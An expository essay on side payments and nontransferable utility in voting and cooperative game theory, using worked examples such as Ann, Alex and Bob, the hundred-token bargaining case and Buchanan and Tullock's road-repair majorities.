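# Nontransferable Utility and Side Payments in Collective Choice

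## Collective choice without payments: the basic ideas

A collective choice is a decision in which a group settles on one outcome that applies to every member, as when a town votes on whether to build a bypass, shareholders vote on a merger, or a country elects a president. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes the general problem as identifying which procedures lead from people's preferences among some alternatives to a collective ordering of those alternatives from better to worse. Social choice theory studies such procedures. Cooperative game theory, a related field, studies what groups can achieve when their members can make binding agreements.

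In private life, money settles many conflicts of this kind. A householder who wants the neighbour's tree gone can offer to compensate the neighbour. In a group decision, a side payment is a transfer of money or another valued good between participants in return for a vote or an outcome. Most elections forbid side payments, and many committees have no practical way to make them, so the people who gain from the result do not compensate those who lose. Theorists call this nontransferable utility. "Utility" is a number for how much an outcome is worth to someone, and "nontransferable" means, roughly, that nobody can hand part of that worth to somebody else at a steady rate.

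The restriction matters so much in voting because there are many voters and few outcomes. People dividing a cake can each try to get a bigger slice, but people electing a mayor all get the same mayor. *5 general voting pathologies* (2018), by the voting-method designer Jameson Quinn, starts from the point that a voter in a single-winner election has no individual advantage to seek and can win only if the voter's whole faction wins equally. "Equally" must mean that they all get the same winner, since they may care about the result to very different degrees. A side payment would change this, because a voter could then gain personally even if the faction lost.

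### Rankings, intensities and majority rule

A ranking lists the options from best to worst but omits intensity, which is how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. For example, a ranked ballot records the same preference for a bypass over the old road whether the voter wants to save a minute on the way to work or to stop lorries passing their bedroom window.

Majority rule is the obvious procedure for choosing between two options. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) cites Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that it is the only rule for such choices that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Neutrality means that the rule favors neither option. Monotonicity means that extra support never hurts an option, and in May's exact version extra support must also break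 a tie.

Another merit of majority rule in this setting is that it gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences. If a voter who prefers the bypass votes against it, the vote either does not change the result or brings about the result the voter likes less. This holds whatever the voter knows or guesses about the others, provided the voter's own opinion of the bypass does not depend on what the others know.

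Majority voting also has a clear weakness, which is that it counts every vote equally, however much the voter cares. Three nearly indifferent voters can therefore outvote two who care deeply, as *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) points out. Suppose a proposal is worth 1 to each of the three and −10 to each of the two. It passes by 3 votes to 2, although its total value, the sum of its values to all five voters, is 3 − 20 = −17. If it were worth −0.1 to each opponent instead, the vote would be the same, but the total value would be 2.8.

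Voters can express more than a ranking on a ballot. In score voting, each voter gives every candidate a number, say from 0 to 100, and the highest total wins. Quinn's *A voting theory primer for rationalists* (2018) calls such methods "rated" and attributes their late arrival in the field to Kenneth Arrow, whose 1950 theorem founded modern social choice theory. Arrow deliberately left them out because he believed they would encourage strategic voting. Quinn finds this a poor reason because ranked methods turned out to encourage it too.

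### Three or more options

With more than two alternatives, "what the majority wants" needs a definition. The usual one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a majority vote between the two.

Suppose a committee of three must decide how to use a plot of land. The first member ranks library, park, car park. The second ranks park, library, car park. The third ranks car park, park, library. Pairwise majority votes depend only on these rankings, not on how strongly each member cares. The park beats the library by 2 to 1, because the second and third members prefer it, and it beats the car park by 2 to 1, because the first and second do. So the park is the Condorcet winner, although only one member ranks it first.

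Condorcet also found that there may be no such winner. If the second and third members each swap their second and third choices, the library beats the park, the park beats the car park, and the car park beats the library, each by 2 to 1. In this majority cycle, whatever the committee chooses, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. This was an early instance of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls a key theme of the modern field, that majority rule is a plausible way to decide but has surprising problems. In his essay on pathologies, Quinn estimates from his own simulations and evidence from real elections that the problem arises in perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of elections.

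### Improvements that everyone can accept

Adding up utilities, as in the example of the three lukewarm voters, requires a common scale on which one person's 10 counts as much as another's. Many economists and philosophers prefer not to assume such a scale. The Pareto criterion, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, does not require one. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement is feasible.

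If two colleagues want to move a meeting from eight to nine and the third does not mind, moving it is a Pareto improvement. If the third would then miss a train, it is not, whether missing the train is a disaster or a mild nuisance. The criterion therefore requires no comparison between people, but a single objector is enough to keep a change from being a Pareto improvement, and there is nearly always an objector in a vote where people disagree.

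Side payments are the classic way to get an objector to agree. The two colleagues could pay for the objector's taxi, for example. Allowing payments enlarges the set of feasible outcomes from "the meeting at eight or at nine" to "the meeting at eight or at nine, together with any payments among the three", and an outcome that was Pareto-efficient in the smaller set may not be efficient in the larger one.

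Payments can take forms other than cash. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2023) models a committee voting on a reform, whose members can promise one another transfers that are due only if the vote goes a certain way. These transfers can be money, favours, commitments about future conduct, or amendments to a bill. When the United States Congress amends a bill to win over a reluctant member, that member benefits from the amendment only if the bill passes, so the amendment works much like a colleague's promise to pay on the same condition. Creditors voting on a plan to reorganise a bankrupt company are in a similar position, because the plan can offer some of them better terms than they would expect from a court.

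In the model, members keep their votes and cast them as they please; the promises change only what each would like to happen. The promises must also balance, so the total that members receive equals the total they pay. Because a payment only transfers value from one member to another, any overall gain has to come from the change of outcome that the payment makes possible.

### The convention that no money changes hands

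Voting theory mostly leaves out payments from the start, and Quinn's primer is unusual in saying so openly. It lists the minimal conditions that theorists generally agree a voting method must meet to be called democratic. These include anonymity, neutrality and unanimity (if all voters prefer one outcome to all the others, that outcome wins). The last condition is that methods typically "do not directly involve money changing hands". Quinn allows for exceptions and later describes one, quadratic voting, in which people buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought. But he holds that there are good reasons to understand elections without money.

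Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi observe in *Optimal Voting Rules* that many collective decisions in practice use only rankings and permit no monetary transfers. These two features can occur separately. Score voting records something about the intensity of preferences but involves no payments, while a show of hands records no intensity, even though the members may have struck bargains beforehand. Some problems with voting come from what the ballot leaves out and would remain if payments were allowed. Others come from the lack of payments and would remain even if everyone knew how much everyone else cared.

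### Ann, Alex and Bob

A small example from Casella and colleagues shows only the second kind of trouble. The version here, with the voters renamed, is from a later survey by Casella and Macé (2020), *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*. Ann, Alex and Bob decide by majority vote between a proposal, A, and the status quo, B. Relative to B, A is worth 12 to Ann, 10 to Alex and −30 to Bob. The numbers are the amounts of money each would be willing to pay to get the result they prefer, and all three voters know them.

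Ann and Alex vote for A, and A wins by 2 to 1. Because there are only two options, A is also the Condorcet winner. Its total value is 12 + 10 − 30 = −8.

Now let Bob pay Ann and Alex 13 each on condition that B stays in place.

| Result | Ann | Alex | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes, no payments | 12 | 10 | −30 | −8 |
| B stays, no payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B stays, Bob pays 13 to each | 13 | 13 | −26 | 0 |

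Compared with the first row, the third leaves Ann better off by 1, Alex by 3 and Bob by 4. These gains add up to 8, the difference in total value between B and A. Payments other than 13 would also work. Ann will accept anything above 12 and Alex anything above 10, while Bob gains as long as he pays less than 30 altogether. The surplus of 8 is the difference between the 30 that Bob could spend and the 22 that the other two need, and the example does not settle who should get it.

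If nobody can pay, only the first two rows remain. Ann would lose 12 and Alex 10 in a move from A to B, so the move is not a Pareto improvement and A is Pareto-efficient. B is Pareto-efficient too, because Bob would lose 30 in a move from B to A. The Pareto criterion therefore doesn't determine which option to choose.

With payments, A is no longer efficient, because all three would prefer B with Bob compensating Ann and Alex. B is efficient, because Ann and Alex together could offer Bob at most 22 to accept a loss of 30. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi state the general principle that, where monetary transfers are feasible, an outcome must maximise total utility to be Pareto-efficient. If another outcome has a higher total, those who gain from the switch gain more than the others lose, so they can compensate the others and still be better off.

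If payments are possible, the −8 measures what the three have lost by failing to make a bargain, and each of them has a selfish reason to regret that failure. Without payments, only Bob has a complaint. Anyone who thinks A is the wrong decision then has to argue that Bob's 30 outweighs the others' 22. That is a moral judgement about how to weigh people against one another, and Ann and Alex are free to reject it.

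Finally, suppose A would cost Bob 15 instead of 30. The vote is still 2 to 1, but the total is now +7. Bob cannot afford to pay the others to give up A, so A is efficient with or without payments. Majority rule picks A in both cases because it counts votes, not the size of gains and losses.

### Efficiency, stability and honesty

An outcome can be efficient without being stable. It is stable if no group has both the votes to change it and a change that would benefit all its members. Without payments, A is stable, since Ann and Alex form a majority and both have what they want. The committee with the plot of land has no stable option. In its majority cycle every option is somebody's favourite, and so Pareto-efficient, yet for each option some majority prefers another. Payments do not necessarily produce stability. Bob needs only one extra vote to keep B, which suggests that his agreement with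 both Ann and Alex may not hold.

In the vote between A and B, people reveal what they really want, for the reason given above. They may not when the group tries to take intensity into account. Suppose each of the three writes down a value for A, the group adds up the numbers, and A passes if the sum is positive. Honest answers add up to −8, so B stays. But if Ann writes 25 instead of 12, the sum becomes +5 and A passes, without any penalty to her. Bob can foresee this and write −60.

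Allowing payments does not by itself solve the problem when people's true values are private. Ann might claim that A is worth 17 to her to get a larger payment from Bob, who could still afford to pay both her and Alex. But if Alex makes the same claim, Bob would have to pay more than 34 in total, and a bargain that would have benefited all three falls through. A similar problem arises when people trade votes for other votes. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* notes that voters who must state their preferences have an incentive to lie about them to make themselves more attractive as trading partners.

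## What it takes for utility to be transferable

Bob's bargain with Ann and Alex depended on the assumption that Ann, who would pay 12 to have A instead of B, would still pay exactly 12 after receiving 13 from Bob or after losing her job. If payments changed what the outcomes were worth to people, nobody could add up the values without first knowing who had paid whom.

Economists write the assumption as a formula. Let x be the outcome the group chooses and tᵢ the money that person i receives, which is negative if i pays. Utility is quasi-linear if

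uᵢ = vᵢ(x) + tᵢ

where vᵢ(x) is what the outcome is worth to person i in money. Payments within the group sum to zero, so if everyone's utility has this form, the group's total utility is the sum of the vᵢ(x), whoever pays whom. A payment moves utility from one person to another at a rate of one for one. That is transferable utility.

Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, show that the formula is equivalent to four conditions on how a person ranks packages, each consisting of an outcome and a sum of money:

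- The person can rank any two packages consistently.
- With the outcome fixed, more money is better.
- Some sum of money makes up for any change of outcome.
- If two packages are equally good, adding the same sum to both leaves them equally good.

The third condition fails for a villager who would not accept any amount of money for the loss of the family graves. The fourth condition is the most important. It rules out income effects, which occur when people's willingness to pay for an outcome depends on how much money they have.

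### One number or a set of payoffs

With transferable utility, a single number, v(S), describes what a coalition S can achieve. Its members can reach any division of payoffs that adds up to v(S) or less. In Kaneko and Wooders's calculation for a majority vote, a majority can choose the outcome, so its v(S) is the highest total value that any outcome gives its members. A minority has to assume the outcome that is worst for it, so its v(S) is the lowest total value that any outcome gives its members.

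Without payments, adding up the members' payoffs is no use, because they cannot share the total. The coalition needs a set, V(S), that lists the combinations of payoffs it can secure. For Ann, Alex and Bob the two descriptions look like this:

| Coalition | v(S), with payments | Best entries in V(S), without payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Alex and Bob | 0 | (12, 10, −30) or (0, 0, 0) |
| Ann and Alex | 22 | (12, 10) |
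| Ann and Bob | 0 | (12, −30) or (0, 0) |
| Alex and Bob | 0 | (10, −30) or (0, 0) |
| Ann alone | 0 | 0 |
| Alex alone | 0 | 0 |
| Bob alone | −30 | −30 |

In the top row, the total of 0 can be divided in infinitely many ways, including the 13, 13 and −26 of Bob's bargain, while the set beside it contains only two divisions.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded cooperative game theory in the 1940s, assumed transferable utility. *Positively Homogeneous Saddle-Functions and Euler’s Theorem in Games* (2025) points out that efficiency in their framework means the largest sum of utilities. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, credits Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg with formalising the theory without assuming transferable utility in 1960. The idea was already around by then, since their article, *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative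 games without side payments*, cites a 1953 abstract by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik on games with ordinal utilities.

Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, lets v(S) stand for the whole set of payoff combinations a coalition can achieve, since a single number can no longer describe them (later writers use the capital V). He uses these sets to define the core, the outcomes that no coalition has both the power and a reason to leave. He requires that if a coalition can secure some combination of payoffs, it can also secure anything worse, and that two separate coalitions can do together whatever they can do apart. He also requires each set to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which is reasonable when members can use joint lotteries over their strategies. A plain vote between A and B has no lotteries, and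 its set is not convex. Later definitions are looser, and Song, Liu and Cui (2026), in *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility*, do not require convexity.

Removing payments also makes the word "secure" ambiguous. It may mean that a coalition has one plan that guarantees certain payoffs whatever outsiders do, or only that it has a suitable reply to each thing outsiders might do. With transferable utility, both meanings give the same number, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Aumann showed that without transferable utility they can give different sets of payoffs. The two meanings still agree in a majority vote among an odd number of people, because a coalition either controls the result or has no say in it.

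### The shape of the frontier

The difference is easiest to see on a graph. We leave Alex out for now and plot Ann's payoff on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Without payments, there are two points, A at (12, −30) and B at (0, 0). Neither is above and to the right of the other, so both are Pareto-efficient.

If Ann and Bob can pay each other, each dot becomes a line with a slope of −1, since whatever one of them gives up the other receives. The payoffs add up to −18 on the line through A and to 0 on the line through B, so B's line is farther out. From any point on A's line, a switch to B with the right payment leaves each of them 9 better off. The Pareto frontier, the set of all efficient points, is therefore B's line alone. With three people, the frontier is a plane.

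A frontier can also be a curve. Suppose two heirs divide £100 and each one's utility is the square root of the money received. The frontier is then a quarter circle. If one heir has everything, giving up the first pound lowers that heir's utility by about 0.05 and raises the other's by 1. Near an equal division, a small transfer lowers one heir's utility by about as much as it raises the other's.

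Utility is transferable in this example, although it looks nontransferable. Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, stress that transferability is a property of people's preferences, and that the numbers that represent them are partly a matter of choice. Utility is transferable if *some* choice of scales makes the frontier a straight line with slope −1 under all prices and incomes. Here, squaring both heirs' utilities converts them back into pounds and makes the quarter circle a straight line.

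No change of scale makes utility transferable when the frontiers for two outcomes cross. Suppose Carla and Dan have £1,000 a week between them and must decide whether their village gets a market hall. Carla shops in the village, and the hall would let her buy 50% more with her money. Dan shops elsewhere and would accept the noise for £200 a week. If Carla has £900, she would pay up to £300 for the hall, because the remaining £600 would then buy as much as £900 does now. She can therefore compensate Dan and still gain. If she has only £300, she would pay at most £100, which is too little to compensate him. Carla and Dan can transfer money freely, but the hall has no definite total value until the division of the money is specified.

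### When money is enough

In *When do market games have transferable utility?* (1985), Ted Bergstrom and Hal Varian settle the question for an economy in which people trade goods. Game theorists liked to assume transferable utility because several of their solution concepts originally required it. Economists were uncomfortable with the assumption because it does not fit exchange economies in general. The answer that Bergstrom and Varian give is that, under some regularity conditions, it fits exactly when people's utility has what economists call the Gorman polar form:

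utility of person i = α(p) × mᵢ + βᵢ(p)

Here p stands for the prices of all goods, mᵢ is the person's income, and the utility is the most the person can get by spending that income. The term βᵢ can vary from person to person, which allows for different tastes. The factor α, the extra utility from one more pound, must be the same for everyone, however rich they are.

A vote is about something that everyone shares, and Chiappori and Gugl extend the result to shared goods. They focus on households, but their theorem covers groups of any size. The worth of an extra pound may depend on the shared decision as well as on prices, as long as it changes equally for everyone. Carla and Dan don't meet this condition because the hall raises the worth of a pound only for her. If Dan shopped in the village too, the hall would also raise the worth of his money by half. Their total utility would then be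 1.5 × 1,000 − 200 = 1,300 with the hall and 1,000 without it, however they divided the £1,000.

It follows that with transferable utility the efficient shared decision is the same however the group divides its money. The decision can also be the same when utility is not transferable. Chiappori and Gugl construct a couple who would buy the same amount of a shared good under every efficient arrangement, but the rate at which his utility can be exchanged for hers varies with the price of something they consume privately. They conclude that the main drawback of assuming transferable utility is that it limits how much the members of a group can differ.

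People also need enough money to pay. The theory usually lets tᵢ be any number, as if everyone had unlimited credit. Kaneko and Wooders defend this assumption for cases where incomes are large compared with the stakes, because nobody runs out of money and the payments are too small to change anyone's willingness to pay by much. By that standard, transferable utility is a good approximation when colleagues decide who gets a parking space, but not when residents vote on whether to demolish some of their homes.

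### Four ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Adding Ann's 12 to Bob's −30 looks like a judgement about how much each of them cares. Kaneko and Wooders call this a misunderstanding. The sum shows which payoffs the group can reach, and that requires no comparison of one person's welfare with another's. Suppose a pound does ten times as much good to a poor voter as to a rich one. The two can exchange money, but each payment from rich to poor creates ten units of well-being for every unit it uses up. The theory restores the one-for-one rate by measuring both voters in pounds, and in doing so discards the comparison. (Whether willingness to pay is a fair measure of what people have at stake is a separate objection to the use of money in voting.)

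Utilities can also be compared where they cannot be transferred. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, judges voting rules by how often they elect the candidate with the highest sum of utilities, in elections without side payments. He concedes that reliable information about interpersonal comparisons is impossible to get, but argues that theorists can still assume a comparison and apply it equally to every rule. That may be enough to rank voting rules, but the losers of an election still cannot receive any of the winners' utility.

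Whether utility is transferable is also a separate question from whether preferences are ordinal, meaning mere rankings, or cardinal, meaning measures of intensity. When nothing is uncertain, transferable utility requires only that people rank packages of outcomes and money in the right way. Their willingness to pay then measures intensity. But intensities can exist without any means of payment. A voter reveals something about intensity, without paying anything, by preferring a 90 per cent chance of the best candidate and a 10 per cent risk of the worst to the certainty of the middle one. Such information matters to bargaining too. Shapley's *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988) argues that a bargaining theory meeting some minimal requirements can use cardinal utilities but not purely ordinal ones.

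Kaneko and Wooders treat a legal ban on payments, which is a rule of the game, as independent of quasi-linearity, which describes what the players want. Ann, Alex and Bob may all have quasi-linear utility and live under an election law that forbids Bob's offer. Repealing the law would not make utility transferable between Carla and Dan. A ban may also have no effect. In another of Kaneko and Wooders's examples, three people decide by majority vote how to divide a dollar. Every division is on the ballot, so a majority can move money between people by choosing among the proposals.

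Lack of cash is a separate obstacle. Suppose payments are legal and Bob's utility is quasi-linear, but he has only 20 to spend. Ann and Alex together need 22, so he cannot compensate both. He could still buy Alex's vote for 11 and keep B, but Ann would lose 12, so this would not be a Pareto improvement. On the graph, a tight budget shortens each sloping line to a small segment around its dot.

### Leaky payments and lotteries

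Payments may also lose some of their value in transfer. If a tax takes a fifth of whatever Bob pays, delivering 22 costs him 27.50. That is less than the 30 he stands to lose, so the bargain is still possible, but the most the three can gain from it falls from 8 to 2.50. If the tax takes more than about 27 per cent, Bob would have to pay over 30, and A becomes efficient again. Favours often lose value in this way, because an afternoon of one person's help may be worth only an hour to the recipient.

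Lotteries can adjust payoffs without money. If the group tosses a coin between A and B, the expected payoffs are 6 for Ann, 5 for Alex and −15 for Bob. Changing the odds moves the expected payoffs along the straight line between the two outcomes, with Bob gaining a constant 2.5 for every 1 that Ann gives up. The line ends at the dots for A and B, however. No lottery gives Ann more than the 12 she already gets from A, so none can replace Bob's payment.

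Uncertainty also makes transferable utility harder to achieve. When theorists use utility numbers to predict choices between gambles, they may change the unit and zero point but may no longer square the numbers, so the two heirs' quarter circle remains a quarter circle. Each heir would accept £25 for certain in place of a coin toss for £100, because the square root of 25 is 5, which is also the average of the toss's two equally likely utilities, 10 and 0. Kaneko and Wooders therefore add a condition of risk neutrality, under which a coin toss for £100 is worth exactly £50. They argue that this is a fair approximation for people who face many such decisions, each small compared with their income, and who can borrow to cover losses.

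### A hundred tokens

*The geometric importance of side payments*, a LessWrong post, gives an example of how much can depend on side payments. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide 100 tokens, and if they fail, they both get nothing. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, while Bob can exchange each of his for 10 million dollars.

A standard prediction for such problems is the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains over what they would get without one. If Alice takes k tokens, she gains 0.01 × k dollars and Bob gains 10,000,000 × (100 − k) dollars. The product is 100,000 × k × (100 − k), which is largest at k = 50. Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million.

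The difference in exchange rates does not affect this division. Multiplying one person's gains by a constant multiplies every product by the same constant, so the same division still gives the largest product. As the post explains, one cannot tell from the token divisions alone whether Bob cares a billion times as much as Alice or merely uses bigger numbers.

If Alice and Bob can pay each other, Bob should cash all the tokens, because any that Alice keeps are nearly wasted. They then have a billion dollars to share. The frontier is a straight line with slope −1, and the Nash solution gives each of them $500 million.

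In the 1967 version of his paper on utility comparison, Shapley proposed a way to treat cases without payments as if payments were possible. An outcome qualifies if a single set of scaling factors for people's utilities makes it both efficient, meaning that the total scaled utility is as large as possible, and equitable. In the token example, the factor that works counts each of Alice's dollars as a billion of Bob's, and the result is again 50 tokens each. The factor doesn't enable Bob to pay Alice, however. Kaneko and Wooders find such factors difficult to interpret, and theorists have argued at length about what they mean.

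In the comments under the LessWrong post, one reader objected that $500 million for Alice was not fair. If she too could cash tokens for $10 million each, the reader argued, everyone would call $500 million each fair, so giving her the same amount when her tokens are worth a cent places no value on Bob's better exchange rate. The post's author replied that the two had started out in essentially identical situations and that Bob's rate was pure luck. The author argued that Alice and Bob contribute equally to the billion dollars because it requires both signatures, and that her ability to turn tokens into pennies is irrelevant. If Bob had paid heavily to acquire his rate, the author added, he should get those costs back first.

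Another commenter doubted that fairness was relevant, since no outside authority makes people maximise a total or share it fairly. On this view, a purely rational Alice should not expect more than $1.00, the most she could get from the tokens without payments. The author replied that they knew of no result supporting that figure, and that Alice can refuse any offer and leave Bob with nothing.

The commenter also maintained that utilities are private and incomparable. The author disagreed, arguing that Alice will accept if Bob offers her $5 million for a token, which shows that he values it more. The trade does show that Bob would pay more for the token but, by Kaneko and Wooders's reasoning, not that the money does him more good than it does Alice.

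The objection about fairness is stronger than it appears. Bob receives $500 million under both Nash solutions, so the entire gain from allowing payments goes to Alice. That result depends on both getting nothing if talks fail. If each already owned 50 tokens, Alice could fall back on 50 cents and Bob on $500 million. Bob would still cash every token, but an equal split of the gains from trade would give Alice $250,000,000.25 and Bob $749,999,999.75.

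## Why deals that would benefit everyone disappear

Whether an outcome is Pareto-efficient depends on which other outcomes are feasible. Proposal A was efficient for Ann, Alex and Bob only until Bob could pay the other two to keep the status quo, B.

A group can therefore have a low total without having passed up an improvement. If Bob cannot pay, B with compensation is not an option for these three people.

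Sometimes a group cannot reach a deal even though one exists. Suppose payments are legal and Bob has the money, but he would pay only after the vote. Once B has won, he has no selfish reason to pay. Ann and Alex can foresee this, so they vote for A, although all three would prefer B with the payments.

A passes in both situations, but the remedies differ. Legalising payments makes the missing outcome possible in the first situation. It does not help people who cannot trust one another's promises. They need a court, a deposit held by a third party or some other reason to keep their word.

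### Three people and their roads

*Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), gives a standard example of the missing outcome. Three people, here called Edith, Frank and Grace, live on different roads and have a third of a dollar each. They can vote by majority to tax everyone equally and spend the money on road repairs. The roads are in decent condition, so a dollar of repairs brings only 5/6 of a dollar in benefits, all of it going to the person who lives on the repaired road.

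Edith and Frank can still gain by voting to tax away the whole dollar and spend half on each of their roads. Each gets repairs worth 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12, which is 1/12 more than the tax each pays. Grace pays the same tax and gets nothing. The payoffs are (5/12, 5/12, 0), which add up to 5/6, so the project wastes 1/6 of a dollar.

If payments are possible, Grace can stop the project. She stands to lose 1/3, while Edith and Frank need only a little over 1/12 each to give it up. She might offer them 1/8 each.

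| Result | Edith | Frank | Grace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs, no payments | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Edith's and Frank's roads repaired | 5/12 | 5/12 | 0 | 5/6 |
| No repairs, Grace pays 1/8 to each | 11/24 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1 |

Everyone prefers the last row to the middle one, and their gains add up to the 1/6 that the project would have wasted.

Without side payments, Grace has nothing to offer Edith and Frank. They pay two thirds of the tax and collect all the benefits, so they gain from any project that returns more than two thirds of its cost. They would vote for repairs that cost a dollar and return 70 cents. The limit is lower in large groups. A majority of 51 voters out of 101 pays barely more than half the tax and would gain from a project that returned 51 cents on the dollar.

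Buchanan and Tullock describe (5/12, 5/12, 0) as lying below the Pareto frontier. Their frontier consists of all the ways to divide a whole dollar, and the three people can reach most of these only by paying one another. Among the outcomes they can reach without payments, (5/12, 5/12, 0) is efficient, because any cut in the repairs or any spending on Grace's road would make Edith or Frank worse off. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that the compensated outcomes do not exist in the game without payments, so the two judgments differ only in which outcomes they use for comparison. Their comparison is useful for deciding whether to permit payments, while the narrower one shows what people can still agree on when payments are impossible.

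Even under a ban, the three might agree to a rule against projects like this before they know who will be in the majority. If each is equally likely to be left out, each would get 5/18 on average from such a project, compared with 6/18 from leaving the roads alone. All three would then prefer the rule, and they could adopt it without paying one another.

### Paying to avoid harm

Grace's payment prevents waste, but it takes at least half of her third of a dollar. Edith and Frank will not accept less than 1/6 between them, so she can keep at most 1/6. If they bargain hard, they can get the whole third, which leaves them with 1/2 each and Grace with nothing, just as if they had repaired the roads. All these results are efficient. Buchanan and Tullock call the precise outcome of the bargaining unimportant, which is true for their purpose of showing that the group reaches the frontier.

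They also separate the efficiency of a situation from the efficiency of a change. Calling off the repairs in return for payment makes all three better off if the repairs would otherwise go ahead. But Grace has less money than she did before anyone proposed repairs. Whether she made a good bargain or paid protection money depends on which of these starting points is used for comparison.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that if a majority is going to exploit a minority, the least wasteful method is a simple transfer. Edith and Frank could take Grace's money directly and leave the roads alone. If a rule forbids such transfers, they have to use the road budget instead, at a cost of 1/6.

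But the same rule can also protect Grace. If repairs returned only 60 cents on the dollar, Edith and Frank would have no project worth voting for, and Grace would keep her third. If direct transfers were allowed, they could take her third however little repairs returned. The rule helps the minority when the available projects are very bad, but it wastes money when they are only moderately bad.

Payments would not help Grace if the roads badly needed work. Suppose half a dollar of repairs is worth a dollar on any of the three roads. Edith and Frank repair their own, and the payoffs are (1, 1, 0). The total of 2 is the highest possible, so there is no waste to fund a deal. Grace still loses her third of a dollar, but Edith and Frank gain 2/3 each, so she cannot offer them enough to stop.

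### One road worth repairing

Payments matter again when some roads need repair more than others. In another version of the example, half a dollar of repairs is worth 1 on Edith's road, 1/2 on Frank's and 1/4 on Grace's, and doubling the spending doubles the benefit. The example is easiest to follow if the dollar is a grant that the three must spend on roads. If they split the bill equally instead, Grace would have little reason to vote to pay a third of a dollar for repairs worth a quarter.

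The whole dollar does the most good on Edith's road, where it is worth 2. But Frank and Grace would get nothing from that plan, so without payments it has only one supporter. If two people form a majority and split the money between their own roads, the possible results are these:

| Majority | Edith | Frank | Grace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edith and Frank | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 1/2 |
| Edith and Grace | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 1/4 |
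| Frank and Grace | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

If Edith can pay for votes, she can make a deal with Frank. Moving his half-dollar to her road costs him 1/2 and brings her 1, so any price between 1/2 and 1 benefits both. She could instead buy Grace's support for anything over 1/4. Buchanan and Tullock think the deal with Grace is more likely because her vote is cheaper. They expect alliances between the people with the most productive projects and those who have the least use for public spending.

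All the money now goes to the best road, whichever two people form the majority, leaving aside whether their alliance would last. Even if the majority is Frank and Grace, they can have Edith's road repaired and make her pay the full 2 for it. The payoffs are then (0, 1, 1), so Edith has the only repaired road but is no better off than without the grant.

When people simply vote for or against a measure, as Buchanan and Tullock point out in *Simple Majority Voting*, an earlier chapter, such exchanges change the result only if the minority cares enough more than the majority, as Bob did when A cost him 30. (They were mainly interested in exchanges of votes for other votes.)

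### Any rule with payments, no rule without them

Buchanan and Tullock argue that the money is wasted because the group lacks full side payments, not because it uses majority voting. They claim that any decision rule takes the group to the frontier with full side payments, but that no rule is certain to do so without them. They test the claim on the two most extreme rules, dictatorship and unanimity, using a dollar that is worth $10 if the group spends it all on Edith's road, $5 on Frank's and $1 on Grace's.

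If Edith is the dictator, she repairs her own road. If Frank is the dictator, he could repair his own road and get $5, but he does better by selling the decision to Edith for between $5 and $10. Grace would sell it too, and since Frank would bid up to $5, Edith would have to pay at least that much. So the money goes to Edith's road whoever is in charge. Without payments, Frank or Grace would spend it on their own road, and the total benefit would be $5 or $1 instead of $10.

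Under unanimity, each person has a veto. Suppose they again start with a third of a dollar each and pay for the repairs with an equal tax. With side payments, they can all agree to repair Edith's road and share the $10, as long as everyone gets back at least their original third of a dollar. They can negotiate over the remaining $9.

Without payments, Frank and Grace can recover their taxes only through repairs to their own roads. Grace needs a third of the money for this, and Frank needs a fifteenth. That leaves three fifths for Edith's road, where it is worth $6. The best plan that nobody would veto is therefore worth about $6.67 in total. It makes Edith much better off, but it is worth about $3.33 less than the best plan with payments.

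Under every rule, switching to the option with the highest total creates a surplus, and the others can use part of it to win over whoever has the power to decide. In Buchanan and Tullock's words, full side payments create "a marketable property right in the individual's political vote". The rule determines who has the power to decide and can therefore charge for it.

Under unanimity, any move away from the starting position must be a Pareto improvement, because everyone can refuse. Majority rule and dictatorship can reach an efficient outcome while leaving some people worse off than if the group had done nothing.

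### The Coase theorem in politics

The claim closely resembles the Coase theorem, which economists derive from a 1960 article by Ronald Coase. According to the theorem, if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on an efficient arrangement no matter who holds the rights at first.

The usual example is a factory whose smoke bothers its neighbours. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock imagine taxing the neighbours to compensate the owners for installing equipment that reduces the smoke. If the smoke does more damage than the equipment costs, everyone can agree to some version of this plan. They conclude that a unanimous vote is equivalent to a test of whether the winners can compensate the losers, if bargaining is free.

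The political version of the Coase theorem replaces property rights with political power. It predicts that societies will choose the policies with the highest total value, whichever group is in charge, and that power will affect only how people share the gains. Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, traces limited forms of this idea to the economists Gary Becker and Donald Wittman. Becker argued that competition between pressure groups pushes governments towards efficient policies, and Wittman argued that democracies with rational voters generally adopt them.

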